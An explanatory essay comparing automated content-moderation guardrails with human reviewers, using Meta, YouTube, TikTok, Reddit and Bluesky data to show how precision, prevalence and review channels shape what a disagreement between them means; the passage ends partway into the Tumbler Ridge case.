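# Disagreement between automated guardrails and human reviewers as a sign of failure in AI content moderation

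## How guardrails and human reviewers divide the work of moderation

Content moderation means deciding whether material that people post online, or exchange with a chatbot, breaks the rules of the service that carries it. Software now makes most of these decisions, and people check some of them. A guardrail is an automated classifier or rule that decides whether content breaks a policy. A reviewer is a person who judges content against the same policy, as an employee, a contractor or a volunteer moderator. The two sometimes disagree about the same item. Disagreement can suggest that the guardrail has failed, since a person who understands the context ought to be the better judge, but whether that inference holds depends a good deal on how items reach reviewers.

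### Guardrails on platforms and around chatbots

On a social platform, guardrails screen posts, videos and comments. YouTube, for example, scans a video or comment as soon as a user tries to publish it. Part of this screening is matching, in which the system compares an upload with hashes, or digital fingerprints, of videos that YouTube has already found to break its rules. The rest is prediction, in which a model estimates whether new material breaks a rule.

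Even matching images is difficult for software. Meta's *How enforcement technology works* (2022) gives the example of a misleading public health image, a screenshot of it with a computer's menu bar across the top, and a nearly identical version in which two changed words make the headline accurate. A person can quickly see that the screenshot should be removed and the accurate version should stay. Software set to require too close a match will miss the screenshot, and software set to allow too loose a match will remove the accurate version too. Meta expects that an over-aggressive system would take down millions of permitted posts this way.

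A chatbot's guardrail screens its conversations with users. *Benchmarking guardrail models for safety, refusal, and latency*, an undated comparison of such systems by the testing firm Artificial Analysis, working with the chipmaker NVIDIA, distinguishes input guards from output guards. An input guard checks the user's prompt before it reaches the main model, and an output guard checks the answer before it reaches the user. The second check is useful because an innocent prompt can still lead an image generator, for instance, to produce an inappropriate picture. Some products use only one of the two. Several of the guardrails in the comparison take a written policy at the time of use, and a human reviewer could work from the same policy. Artificial Analysis wrote one for them under which a request for pipe-bomb instructions is a violation but a question about the deadliest terrorist attacks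 in history is not.

These checks run while the user waits, which leaves little time for human review. Reviewers normally read a stored copy of a chatbot exchange after the user has received the answer or refusal.

### From score to action

Suppose someone writes an insult, possibly as a joke, under a friend's photograph. The guardrail gives the comment a bullying score of, say, 0.72 on a scale from 0 to 1. The platform needs thresholds to turn this estimate into a decision. It might delete anything above 0.95, send anything between 0.60 and 0.95 to a reviewer, and leave the rest alone. (These numbers are invented; real thresholds vary by policy and product.) At Meta, one model makes the prediction, and a separate enforcement system determines whether to delete the item, demote it so that fewer people see it, or send it to a review team.

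With a score of 0.72, the comment goes to a human reviewer. *How review teams work* gives bullying as one example of content that Meta sends to reviewers, since the meaning of an insult often depends on the relationship between the people involved. The comment joins a queue, which Meta orders by severity and two other factors, and a reviewer then reads it and decides what to do with it.

Any score above the lower threshold counts here as a flag, meaning the guardrail has decided that the item breaks the policy. A reversal is when the reviewer finds a flagged item harmless. The reviewer's decision can then be used for training, and Meta expects its technology to become more accurate after learning from thousands of these decisions.

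Lowering a guardrail's threshold catches more violations but also flags more permitted content. Artificial Analysis advises social platforms and consumer chatbots to favor letting safe content through, and clinical tools or child-safety systems to favor catching every violation, even if that means more false alarms.

Thresholds also determine how much work reviewers do. YouTube generally sends automatically flagged content to reviewers unless it is highly certain, as with spam and re-uploads of videos it has already judged. According to *How technology detects violations*, Meta removes most violating posts automatically and sends reviewers only some of what its systems detect. TikTok removed about 104 million uploads in the European Union in the first half of 2026. Social Media Today (2026) reports that 94.1% of those removals involved no human review, which leaves about six million that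 did. TikTok had 3,738 moderators covering the EU in that period, down from 6,354 in October 2024.

Meta is moving the same way. In March 2026 it said it would rely less on outside contractors, according to Bloomberg's *Meta to Reduce Role of Outside Content Moderators in Favor of AI* (2026). Under the plan in Meta's *Transforming content enforcement with AI* (2026), people still write the policies, train and evaluate the models, and make the most complex and consequential decisions. Before deploying a new model, Meta compares the model's decisions with those of its most experienced reviewers. In early tests on adult sexual solicitation, Meta found that its AI systems caught more than twice as much violating content as people did, with over 60% fewer mistakes.

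Some Meta staff told the *Guardian* that the new systems miss nuance, particularly in languages other than English, and take down posts that should stay up (Harrison Dupré, 2026, *Meta’s Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken*). Meta replied that in its latest tests the systems made 13% fewer mistakes than humans and found 10% more violations. Both accounts can be true, because Meta's figures are averages and the complaints concern the hard cases.

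Researchers have not settled how to divide moderation between software and people. *Factors That Matter* (Mahlow, 2026), a review of the literature on moderation, found that "human in the loop" covers very different arrangements, and identified 14 factors that influence whether the human part is meaningful. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller et al., 2026), a report from the US standards institute NIST written after three workshops in 2025, listed the balance between automated and human-validated monitoring among the open questions.

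Where software handles the clear cases and passes the unclear ones to human reviewers, the reviewers spend their time on unusually difficult content, about which two careful people might also disagree.

### Four outcomes and three rates

A guardrail can flag content that breaks the policy (a correct flag), flag permitted content (a false positive), pass content that breaks the policy (a false negative), or pass permitted content (a correct pass).

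If a service carries 1,000,000 messages a day and 1% of them break the policy, 10,000 messages violate it each day. A guardrail that catches 90% of these flags 9,000 and misses 1,000. If it also wrongly flags 0.5% of the 990,000 permitted messages, it flags another 4,950.

| | Flagged | Passed | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Breaks the policy | 9,000 correct flags | 1,000 false negatives | 10,000 |
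| Permitted | 4,950 false positives | 985,050 correct passes | 990,000 |
| Total | 13,950 | 986,050 | 1,000,000 |

Three rates summarise the table. Prevalence is the share of all content that breaks the policy, here 1%. Recall is the share of violating items that the guardrail flagged, here 90%. Precision is the share of flagged items that break the policy, here 9,000 out of 13,950, or about 65%.

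So the guardrail classifies more than 99% of messages correctly, but more than a third of its flags are wrong. Permitted messages outnumber violating ones by 99 to 1, so even a small error rate on them produces thousands of false positives. Precision gets worse as violations get rarer. If prevalence were 0.1% and the guardrail stayed the same, it would produce 900 correct flags and 4,995 false positives, a precision of about 15%.

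The same errors can look trivial or serious depending on the denominator. In the example, false positives are about 0.5% of the day's messages but 35% of the flags. Meta has published figures of both kinds. *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) puts wrongful removals at less than 0.1% of everything people produced on Facebook and Instagram in one quarter. *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026) gives a precision of around 91% on Facebook and 92% on Instagram at the end of the first half of 2026, which means that roughly one in eleven enforcement actions on Facebook was against permitted content. The two reports' figures come from different periods, but most of the gap between them comes from the different denominators. The precision figures also cover removals that reviewers decided, so they don't measure guardrails alone.

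In *False Positive Volume*, Meta describes how it converts a percentage into a count of errors by calculating the errors separately for each type of violation and adding them up. A single precision figure for the whole platform would be misleading because spam would dominate it. Each quarter, Meta acts on hundreds of millions of pieces of spam on Facebook but fewer than ten million pieces of content for violence and incitement.

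Platforms tend to measure prevalence as a share of views rather than of posts because, as Meta's *Prevalence* explains, a violating post may reach a million people or nobody. By that measure, violent and graphic content made up 0.20% to 0.21% of Facebook views in the second quarter of 2026, and adult nudity and sexual activity made up 0.07% to 0.08%. Prevalence can be much higher in chatbot traffic. ToxicChat, which Artificial Analysis used in its comparison, is a set of real prompts to a public chatbot demonstration, and about 7% of its test prompts are toxic. The 1% in the example falls between the Facebook and ToxicChat figures.

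All these rates depend on a reference label, the judgment treated as correct when counting errors. The example stipulates the right answers, but on a real service people have to supply them. To estimate precision, Meta samples content it has acted on and has people label it again. According to Meta's *Precision*, two people may label the same item, with a third breaking the tie if they differ, which is a simple form of adjudication.

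Reviewers' labels can change without any change in the content. In late 2025, the measured prevalence of adult nudity on Instagram rose from 0.06–0.07% to 0.09–0.11%. Meta attributed the apparent rise to better reviewer training and revised workflows, which had changed how people labelled the samples. According to the European Commission, the EU's Digital Services Act requires platforms to report the accuracy and error rate of their automated moderation. Those figures also depend on reviewers' labels.

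### How disagreement comes to light

Disagreement between a guardrail and a reviewer is visible only when an item reaches both. This happens through four main channels, each covering a different part of the table above.

Most commonly, human reviewers work through a queue of flagged items, where they can confirm correct flags and reverse false positives. If they read all 13,950 flags in the example and made no mistakes, they would reverse 4,950. They would not see any of the 1,000 violating messages that the guardrail passed, so any estimate based only on flagged items would be biased.

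User appeals can also show where human reviewers disagree with guardrails. When a user appeals a removal on YouTube, a person upholds or reverses it. Appeals reveal false positives and, when they fail, correct flags, but only for users who appeal. The European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (2026) reports almost 50 million reversals in two years. That total includes decisions about accounts as well as content, and it does not separate out decisions made by software. Appeals provide evidence about human judgment only when a person reviews them. At Meta, people make the final decision on appeals against disabled accounts.

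Users in the EU can also take a dispute to an outside body such as Appeals Centre Europe, which hears complaints about content that a platform left up as well as content it removed. Appeals Centre Europe needs to see the content to judge it, but according to its *Transparency Report* (2026), platforms were unable or unwilling to hand over the content in the vast majority of its cases about suspended accounts between April 2025 and March 2026.

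User reports can reveal the opposite error, a false negative, in which the guardrail misses content that breaks the rules. Any logged-in YouTube user can report a video, and YouTube acts on the report only after a reviewer has checked it. The reviewer's decision shows whether the guardrail missed a violation or was right to let the video through. YouTube received more than 30 million reports on videos in the last three months of 2017. Reports probably work less well for chatbots, because no bystander sees the exchange and a user who gets a harmful answer may have wanted it.

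The remaining channel is the blind audit, in which the service draws a random sample from all its content, both flagged and passed, and reviewers judge each item without seeing the guardrail's decision. This can reveal all four outcomes, but reviewers must judge many items to find a few errors. A random thousand messages from the example would contain, on average, five false positives and one false negative.

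| Channel | What people check | Outcomes it can reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Routine review of flags | Flagged items in a queue | Correct flags, false positives |
| User appeals | Removed or blocked items that users contest | Correct flags, false positives |
| User reports | Items still visible that users object to | False negatives, correct passes |
| Blind audit | A random sample of everything | All four |

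Platforms publish results from samples that resemble parts of such an audit. YouTube has reviewers judge a sample of viewed videos to estimate what share of views went to violating content, and Meta estimates prevalence in much the same way. These samples include violations that reached an audience, whether the guardrail missed them or caught them late. They don't include permitted posts that a guardrail blocked before anyone saw them, so Meta uses separate precision samples to find those. Even a large sample may contain too few cases of very rare violations to estimate their prevalence, and Meta then reports only an upper limit.

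### Four readings of a disagreement

A disagreement from any channel shows at first only that two judgments conflict. Suppose the reviewer reverses the flag on the comment under the photograph. The guardrail may have been wrong because it scored the insult without the friendly exchange around it. The reviewer may have been wrong because they read quickly and missed a threat in the second half of the comment. The rule may be unclear if it prohibits insults but doesn't say whether banter between friends counts as one. Or people may disagree about the comment itself, so that another equally careful reviewer with the same rule and context would have found it cruel.

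## The first view: the guardrail made the mistake

When a reviewer restores a comment that a guardrail removed, services generally treat the reviewer as right. There are good reasons to use the human decision as the reference label, based on what a person can know about the content and who is accountable for the decision.

### Context and answerability

A guardrail judges an item from its text or image and any other signals its designers supply. A reviewer can read the rest of the conversation, recognise a joke, and know that members of one forum use a word differently from outsiders. *The Gray Area* (Alipour, Phadke and colleagues, 2026) gives examples from Reddit, a site of many separate communities (subreddits) where volunteer moderators enforce local rules with help from bots. In one comment, a self-described "europoor" joked about keeping some body fat until spring. Reddit's AutoModerator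 bot removed it because a filter for racism included the word "europoor". AutoModerator also removed a comment about people being "too entrenched in education" because a filter enforcing a ban on transgender topics searched for the letters "tren". The match with "entrenched" was no evidence that the comment broke the rule.

A modern language model would probably not make that error, because it processes whole sentences. It would still lack information about a friendship between two users or a long-running joke in a community unless someone supplied it.

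The argument from answerability is that people can answer for their decisions, whether or not they are more accurate than software. A reviewer can give reasons, hear the user's side and change the decision, and an employer can retrain a reviewer who keeps getting things wrong. A language model can also write out reasons, but nobody can hold it responsible for them. York and McSherry (2026), in *Automated Moderation Is Here to Stay*, a post for the digital rights group EFF, recommend that software flag and prioritise content while people interpret context and decide appeals. They also want users to be able to supply context when they appeal.

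Meta has promised human review in high-stakes cases. In October 2026 the campaign of Brazil's president, Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva, complained to the country's electoral court that Meta was restricting its posts. Meta denied favoring either candidate and blamed technical errors. *Meta says automation wrongly took down No Kings* (Wallace, 2026) reports that Meta listed 17 measures for the court, including a promise that if software restricted either campaign's ad accounts, a person would check the decision within two hours. The same month, Meta suspended the Instagram account of No Kings, a US protest coalition, for about 90 minutes during a national day of action. A Meta spokesman first attributed the suspension to unusually high activity, and a day later to security systems that had detected an AI tool reading profiles and posts.

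These admissions support the first view, but a company accused of political bias has a reason to prefer a technical explanation. Brazil's electoral prosecutors argued that the errors varied by candidate, which in their view undermined Meta's account.

Human decisions are also becoming less common. By June 2026 large language models had replaced reviewers for about half of Meta's review requests, according to *Financial Times* reporting that Wallace cites. Constantin (2026) reports in *Meta’s AI moderation is wrongly banning accounts* that people who lose an account by mistake can often appeal only to more AI. If that appeal succeeds, one AI system has overruled another, and the arguments from context and answerability give no reason to trust the second over the first.

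### What moderators reversed on Reddit

Individual blunders don't show how often people overrule guardrails, or in which direction. For that, Alipour and colleagues collected the moderation logs of 24 subreddits that had chosen to publish them. The logs cover five years and about 4.3 million approvals and removals, on 3.7 million separate items. The guardrails in this setting are bots, which took 44% of these actions. The researchers counted any account with "auto", "bot" or "modlogs" in its username as a bot, which gave 67 bots and 783 human moderators.

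In the study, a case counted as disputed if at least two moderators, human or bot, took conflicting actions on the same item. Disputed cases made up 13.54% of all actions, and 46% of those involved at least one bot. The researchers then sorted the disputes by who acted first and who acted last.

| First to act | Last to act | Share of disputed sequences |
|---|---|---:|
| Bot | Human | 87.00% |
| Human | Human | 7.79% |
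| Bot | Bot | 4.47% |
| Human | Bot | 0.73% |

In 93.46% of the sequences that began with a bot and ended with a human, a human approved the content directly after a bot removed it. Multiplying the two percentages shows that this pattern accounts for about 81% of all disputed sequences. The researchers call it overmoderation by bots.

If 46% of disputes involved a bot, the other 54% involved only humans, so at least 54% of the sequences should run from human to human. The table has about 8%, and the paper doesn't explain the gap. Counting individual actions in one figure and whole cases in the other would explain it only if the average dispute among humans contained about 14 times as many actions as the average dispute involving a bot, which seems unlikely. So bots may have set off under half of the disputes or around nine in ten. It is more certain that when a bot and a person conflicted,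 the bot had usually removed something that the person then restored.

Most bot actions went unchallenged. The researchers counted about 267,000 actions in disputes involving a bot, not all necessarily by bots, so at most 14% of the bots' 1.9 million actions were disputed. Moderators may have agreed with the rest or never looked at them. In the political subreddits, AutoModerator removed comments for words such as "idiot" and "insane", including one whose writer was describing their own scrolling, and moderators there rarely reversed these removals. The researchers read this as a difference in local culture. It also means that a bot's flag can be just as clumsy when moderators let it stand as when they reverse it.

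#### Whether the reversed cases were easy

If the guardrail was simply wrong, the disputed comments should be fairly easy to judge. Alipour and colleagues tested this on a sample of 24,000 cases, 1,000 from each subreddit, half of which ended in approval and half in removal. They trained a classifier to predict the final decision from the comment's text alone, and scored each comment by how much the text helped:

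score = log₂(probability of the final decision, given the text) − log₂(probability of that decision without the text)

Since the sample was evenly split, the second probability is about 0.5. If the classifier gave the actual decision a probability of 0.9, the comment scores about 0.85, which means the text made the decision fairly clear. If the classifier gave it only 0.1, the comment scores about −2.3, which means the text was misleading.

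Disputes among humans scored lower than undisputed human decisions, as expected for hard cases. Disputes involving a bot scored higher than undisputed human decisions. Their text gave unusually clear evidence for the final outcome, which fits the view that a crude filter removes ordinary comments and a person restores them. Part of the effect may instead arise because most bot disputes end in approval, so a classifier that tends to approve ordinary-sounding comments would do well on them.

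The researchers also gave six language models each subreddit's name, description and rules, and asked whether to approve or remove the comment. The strongest, Llama 70B, had a macro-F1 score of 0.59 on disputes involving a bot and 0.51 on disputes among humans. Macro-F1 averages performance on approvals and removals. A perfect judge scores 1, and random guessing on an evenly split sample scores about 0.5. Even with the written rules, the model matched the moderators only modestly on the clearer cases. The moderators may have relied partly on information that wasn't in the text. The models were small or mid-sized, and none was newer than 2025, so the result is weak evidence of what stronger models could do.

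#### Limits of the Reddit evidence

The most serious limit is that the study defines the last action in a case as the correct one. If a moderator carelessly restored a threat, the data would show a person correcting a bot. The 87% figure therefore shows only who acted last. An audit that checked each decision against the community's written rules could produce a different result.

The researchers defend trusting the last action by pointing to experience. In 11,587 pairs of conflicting actions by two people, the moderator who made the reversal had served 51 days longer on average. But that's a small gap among moderators whose starting dates span more than a decade, and the pairs don't include people overruling bots.

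Some reversals may not be corrections. According to one bot notice in the logs, its subreddit was "spam filtering all comments by default" as a precaution against intervention by Reddit's staff. Under a policy like that, the bot holds every comment and a human releases the acceptable ones, so a removal followed by an approval is what the moderators intended. About 40% of the comments entered the logs because moderators had put a whole thread under review, and restoring such a thread is weak evidence about any one comment in it. The study doesn't report how many of the bot-to-human sequences arose in these ways.

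The sample is also unusual because subreddits had to opt in to public logging, and those that did were mostly political and controversial, such as r/conspiracy and r/socialism. Their bots relied largely on keywords, and the researchers discarded all data from after November 30, 2022, the day ChatGPT came out, to keep language models from affecting the results. The findings are good evidence about keyword filters but much weaker evidence about the guardrails that large platforms and chatbots use now.

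### How Meta counts its own mistakes

Meta says its newest AI systems make fewer mistakes than its reviewers, but it still uses human labels to measure its mistakes. Its main measure is the precision of its enforcement.

Suppose Meta draws 2,000 items at random from everything it removed on Facebook in a quarter. (The sample size is invented.) People relabel the items, with a tiebreaker where two labellers differ, and find that 1,820 broke the rules. Estimated precision is then 1,820 out of 2,000, or 91%. Another 2,000 items would give a slightly different answer, so Meta reports a range instead of a single number. For a simple random sample, the 95% margin is

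1.96 × √(0.91 × 0.09 / 2,000) ≈ 0.013

which gives a range from 89.7% to 92.3%. If Meta repeated the exercise 100 times with new samples, about 95 of the resulting ranges should contain the true figure.

The range accounts for sampling error but not for labellers' mistakes. If true precision were 91% and labellers got 3% of items wrong in each direction, measured precision would be about 88.5%, and a larger sample wouldn't correct the error. Meta acknowledges that labellers make mistakes but believes these don't usually affect the result.

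Meta's *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025) gave the first global precision figures, above 90% on Facebook and above 87% on Instagram. By mid-2026, precision was around 91% on Facebook and 92% on Instagram. Instagram's share of mistaken actions had therefore fallen from under 13% to about 8%, while Facebook's had hardly changed.

#### From a percentage to a number of posts

Meta counts wrongful removals separately for each type of violation, because spam would otherwise dominate the result. In a hypothetical example, if Facebook removed 300 million pieces of spam with 95% precision and 8 million posts for violence and incitement with 70% precision, the combined precision would be about 94%.

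| Violation | Removals | Precision | False positives |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Spam | 300 million | 95% | 15.0 million |
| Violence and incitement | 8 million | 70% | 2.4 million |
| Both | 308 million | 94.4% | 17.4 million |

The combined precision is 94.4%, almost the same as for spam alone. Applying that figure to the violence removals would give about 450,000 false positives instead of 2.4 million. Most of the wrongly removed posts, which may include some by journalists covering a war, would be left out of the count. Calculating precision separately for each violation type avoids this if each type has a large enough sample. When a sample is too small, Meta uses the precision of the next broader category, which can bring back some of the distortion for rare violations.

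Meta charts the resulting counts in its *Cross-Policy Data*. In *Meta touts reduction in policy enforcement 'mistakes'*, an article on the conservative news site The Post Millennial, Nightingale reports more than 36.5 million false positives on Facebook and 16.2 million on Instagram for the third quarter of 2025. Together that is about 570,000 wrongful removals a day.

#### How many of these mistakes were the guardrail's

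Meta's figures combine removals by software with removals by reviewers, so the software's own precision is less certain the more removals reviewers make. If software made 95% of removals and overall precision was 91%, the software's precision would be between 90.5% (if the reviewers were always right) and 95.8% (if they were always wrong). If software made only half of the removals, its precision could be anywhere from 82% to 100%. Meta removes most violating posts automatically, so the narrower range is probably closer to the truth, and on that assumption guardrails made most of the mistakes.

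Changes over time also support this view. Nightingale reports that during 2025 Meta said it had cut enforcement mistakes in the United States by more than 75%, and Meta credited "more targeted deployment of automated systems" for further progress in the third quarter. If using automation more selectively reduces mistakes, automation was presumably causing many of them. But Meta had also dropped a number of restrictions on topics such as immigration and gender in January 2025, which could account for some of the reduction, because posts can't be wrongly removed under rules that no longer exist.

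A clearer example came in the last quarter of 2025, when false positives more than doubled for a very brief period. Meta blamed a bug without saying where it was, but a software fault explains such a large, sudden jump much more easily than thousands of reviewers getting worse at the same moment.

### The leaked figure on Arabic posts

Arguments that guardrails are to blame often cite an older statistic from internal Facebook documents, which Frances Haugen, a former product manager there, disclosed in 2021. According to York and McSherry, the documents showed that Facebook's algorithms for detecting terrorist content wrongly deleted nonviolent Arabic posts 77% of the time.

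But an Associated Press report from the time, *Facebook's language gaps weaken screening of hate, terrorism* (MPR News, 2021), attributes what appears to be the same figure to human moderators, who flagged inoffensive Arabic posts as terrorist content "77 percent of the time". Neither account says what the percentage is a share of. It more plausibly means that 77% of some set of terrorism removals were mistaken, since it can hardly mean that Facebook deleted 77% of all harmless Arabic posts. Without the denominator, the figure can't be compared with Meta's current precision figures.

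Other passages in the documents are more direct about the software's mistakes. One says that Facebook relied too heavily on AI filters in the Middle East, which led to "a lot of false positives and a media backlash". Facebook also found that it had been wrong in nearly half of the Arabic takedowns that users appealed. CDT (2024), a report from the nonprofit Center for Democracy and Technology, says that automated systems still struggle with the Arabic dialects of North Africa because their training data is inadequate and unrepresentative, and because they miss the cultural nuances that give words their meaning.

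Facebook's Arabic moderators had a similar problem. MPR News reported that most were Moroccan and had to judge posts in around 30 dialects, sometimes using Google Translate. Facebook's own documents recommended hiring moderators from more countries and assigning them only to dialects they knew. A Moroccan reviewer who reads an Iraqi post through Google Translate lacks much of the context that was supposed to make human decisions more reliable than the guardrail's.

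## The second view: the reviewer made the mistake

A reviewer who relies on a machine translation can mistakenly restore a real threat as easily as a guardrail can remove a joke. If the guardrail is accurate enough, most reversals are reviewer mistakes like this one, so a disagreement is stronger evidence of an error by the reviewer than by the guardrail.

### How precision changes the meaning of a reversal

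Suppose a guardrail flags 10,000 items with 98% precision, so 9,800 flags are correct and 200 are false positives. Reviewers check them all and get 5% of each kind wrong. They wrongly overturn 490 correct flags (5% of 9,800) and rightly overturn 190 false ones (95% of 200). Of the 680 reversals, 72% are reviewers' mistakes.

The guardrail in the million-message example had a precision of about 64.5%. If the same reviewers checked 10,000 of its flags, they would wrongly overturn about 323 and rightly overturn about 3,372, so only about 9% of their reversals would be errors. They would be just as careful as before, but would have far more false positives to find.

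For a guardrail with precision p and reviewers with error rate e,

share of reversals that are reviewer errors = pe / (pe + (1 − p)(1 − e))

The share is exactly half when p = 1 − e, that is, when the guardrail's flags are right as often as the reviewers are.

| Guardrail's precision | Correct flags overturned | False positives overturned | Reviewer errors as a share of reversals |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
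| 64.5% | 323 | 3,372 | 9% |
| 91% | 455 | 855 | 35% |
| 95% | 475 | 475 | 50% |
| 98% | 490 | 190 | 72% |

The 91% row matches the precision that Meta reported for Facebook in mid-2026, for software and reviewers together.

Because the reviewers make the final decision, 500 of the 10,000 decisions end up wrong whatever the guardrail's precision. Review reduces the number of mistakes from 3,550 to 500 with the weaker guardrail, but raises it from 200 to 500 with the 98% guardrail. A service that worries mainly about silencing people might still want review with the 98% guardrail, since it cuts wrongful removals from 200 to 10, but it also puts 490 violating items back online.

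The service could do better by checking each reversal as a possible mistake by the reviewer. If a second reviewer, also wrong 5% of the time, makes the final decision on only the 680 reversals, about 44 mistakes remain. This estimate is optimistic because it assumes that the two reviewers' errors are independent, and a post that misleads one careful person may well mislead another.

A bigger difficulty is that platforms mostly send reviewers the doubtful flags. Even if 98% of a guardrail's flags are correct overall, the share could be much lower in the review queue, and a reversal there would usually be justified.

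### Why reviewers make mistakes

Reviewers have many rules to apply. Majumdar, Paul and colleagues (2026), in *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?*, counted about 3,000 words in Bluesky's moderation policy, 9,400 in X's, 10,600 in TikTok's and 26,300 in Meta's. At 250 words a minute, Meta's policy would take more than an hour and a half to read, and a reviewer has to remember the exceptions while working through a queue.

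OpenAI's *Using GPT‑4 for content moderation* (2023) adds that moderators interpret the same policy differently and that some take longer than others to adapt to a change, whereas a language model can apply new wording immediately. Repeated exposure to disturbing material also exhausts people, which probably makes them less accurate.

Sometimes the software has more context than the reviewer, the reverse of what the main argument for the first view assumes. In a test that Meta (2026) described in March, an AI system stopped an account takeover after it detected a login from a new location, a changed password and edits to the profile. Each of these looks harmless to a person who sees it in isolation. A reviewer who saw only the profile edits and overruled the system would have been wrong because they didn't know about the login and the password change.

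Software can check the reviewer's reasoning as well as the verdict. *Large Language Models in the Abuse Detection Pipeline* (2026), a survey of the field, describes agents that read a moderator's written decision and look for misunderstandings of the content. Similar agents already check reviews in academic publishing.

### Meta's claim that AI outperforms its reviewers

Meta's claims for its software have become broader over time. Meta's *Integrity Reports, First Quarter 2025* (2025) described language models as starting to exceed human performance "for select policy areas". Meta was already using the models to take posts out of review queues when it was highly confident that the posts were harmless. The adult solicitation test it announced in March 2026 covered one policy area. By November, in the statement that Harrison Dupré quotes, Meta claimed that its newer systems on average made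 13% fewer mistakes than humans "when enforcing against violating content" and found 10% more violations.

If that is right, Meta's reviewers are now less accurate on average than its automated systems. But the percentages are relative, and Meta did not give the error rates behind them. A 13% improvement would reduce the share of removals that were mistaken to 8.7% if the reviewers' rate was 10%, or to about 1.7% if it was 2%.

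The statement also leaves out which posts Meta tested, how it chose them and which languages they were in. Meta says the new systems work in languages spoken by 98% of people online, compared with about 80 languages before. Results could still be poor in some of them even if the average is good. Suppose reviewers made 100 mistakes in the test, 95 in major languages and 5 in smaller ones. If AI made 76 mistakes in the major languages and 11 in the smaller ones, it would make 13% fewer mistakes overall but more than twice as many in the smaller languages. That would fit the complaints from Meta's staff about languages other than English.

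Meta also didn't say whose judgment counted as correct. If the reference labels came from the experienced reviewers Meta tests its models against before deployment, every disagreement with them counted as an AI mistake. Such a test could show that AI is more accurate than the average reviewer, but not that it is more accurate than those experienced reviewers.

The Oversight Board, which reviews Meta's content decisions, responded to the March plan within days. In *Meta’s Latest Approach Helps Deliver Content Moderation At Scale*, its co-chairs, Aswad, Carozza and colleagues, accepted that better models could reduce wrongful removals and improve moderation in languages that Meta has served badly. They warned that AI still struggles with sarcasm, humor and coded language, and urged Meta to publish its test results so that outsiders could see how the models perform across cultures and in conflict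 zones. They also wanted independent oversight whether people or software make the decisions. The November percentages came without the data behind them, so they fall well short of what the co-chairs asked for.

### What published comparisons found

In 2023, OpenAI compared GPT-4 with human moderators, using labels from its own policy experts. The Decoder's *Content moderation might undergo a rapid transformation with GPT-4* reported that GPT-4 did about as well as lightly trained moderators, and that well-trained moderators beat it in every area tested, often by a small margin. The result is mainly of historical interest because GPT-4 is now far behind current models, but it does show how much depends on the reviewer's training. When a lightly trained moderator disagreed with GPT-4, the moderator was no more likely to be right than the model, while an expert usually was.

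Professional reviewers did better than the models in a comparison by the brand-safety company Zefr. In *AI vs. Human Moderators*, Levi, Levi and colleagues (2025) tested how well six models could find material that some advertisers avoid, such as drugs or military conflict, in 1,500 social media videos. The reviewers had an F1 score of 0.98 and the best models 0.91. F1 combines precision and recall, and is high only when both are high.

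One of those models, Gemini 2.0 Flash, had a precision of 84%, and the reviewers missed about 3% of the risky videos. If the model and the reviewers made mistakes independently, the reviewers would be wrong about one in seven times when they reversed the model's flags. But the reviewers' score may be too high, because it came from a senior colleague who verified a sample of their work. If that colleague could see the original answers, they may have accepted some doubtful ones.

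In one case the senior colleague agreed with the models rather than the reviewer. All six models had classified a video about Dexter, a fictional serial killer, under death, injury and military conflict, and the reviewer had not. But all six were wrong about a Japanese video on caffeine addiction, which they classified under drugs, alcohol and tobacco. When all the models disagree with a reviewer, that is a good reason to check the reviewer's decision again, but the models can all make the same mistake.

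The models in that comparison are now old. Majumdar and colleagues used more recent ones, including Google's Gemini 3.5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6, on 4,000 Bluesky posts. Two of the researchers labelled each post independently and a third settled any disagreement. In a random sample of 1,000 posts, 27 broke Bluesky's rules.

| On 1,000 random posts | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Gemini 3.5 | 0.55 | 0.67 | 0.60 |
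| GPT-5.6 | 0.31 | 0.58 | 0.41 |
| Bluesky's own system | 1.00 | 0.12 | 0.22 |

Bluesky's system, which combines software with human moderators, scored low because it missed violations, and human moderators probably never saw most of those posts. The comparison measures how much of the network Bluesky covers, and provides little evidence about how well moderators judge the posts they read. The recall figures are also rough because there were only 27 violating posts. Gemini's recall could plausibly be anywhere from about 50% to 85%.

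Better evidence of mistaken decisions comes from 1,000 posts that Bluesky had labelled as harmful. The researchers judged that about 16% of them were permitted. Human moderators assign three of the nine labels in that sample (rude, intolerance and threat), so some of the mistakes may be theirs.

The results for Gemini 3.5 also show how much the second view depends on which posts are reviewed. On the random posts, the model's precision was 55%, so reviewers with a 5% error rate would be wrong in only about 6% of their reversals. On the posts that Bluesky had already labelled, most of which did break the rules, its precision was 88%, and the same reviewers would be wrong in about 28% of their reversals. Even with a strong recent model, then, most reversals would be correct unless reviewers erred much more often than 5% of the time.

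Some guardrails do far worse. A version of Meta's Llama model built for safety screening scored 0.14 on the random posts, while the general model it came from scored 0.44. A reviewer who often disagreed with the specialised version would probably be doing a good job.

### When reviewers' labels drift

Reviewers' standards can also change over time. In the third quarter of 2025, Meta reported that the measured prevalence of adult nudity and graphic violence had risen on Facebook and Instagram, as had that of bullying on Facebook. It attributed the increases largely to changes in reviewer training and workflow, and gave the same explanation when the measured prevalence of nudity rose again on Instagram the next quarter.

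That further rise was about 50%, using the midpoint of each published range. If the change in labelling explains all of the increase and the newer labels are right, reviewers had previously missed about a third of the nudity in the samples. A guardrail that flagged those images would have seemed too strict before the retraining and accurate afterwards, even if its software had not changed.

This is good evidence that the reference label can change, though Meta's explanation is hard to check from outside, and some of the rise could have been real. A stronger test would be to have the retrained reviewers label old samples again without seeing the earlier labels, and count how many decisions changed.

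Meta is again changing how it measures prevalence. In March 2026, it said it had begun using AI to help and that its next reports would reflect this. In those reports, Meta estimated that nudity made up 0.07–0.08% of views on Facebook in the second quarter of 2026, down from 0.10–0.11% at the end of 2025, and credited language models that had closed gaps in enforcement. The models may well have removed more nudity, but if AI also helped label the samples, part of the drop could come from the new measurement method, especially if the measuring tools and the guardrails tend to miss the same images.

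### Agreeing on the violation but not on the response

On February 10, 2026, an 18-year-old killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. OpenAI had banned the killer's ChatGPT account eight months earlier. O'Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice president of global policy, wrote to Canada's AI minister that an automated system had detected the account. Human reviewers then had to decide whether the user had broken the usage policy and whether to refer the account to the police.

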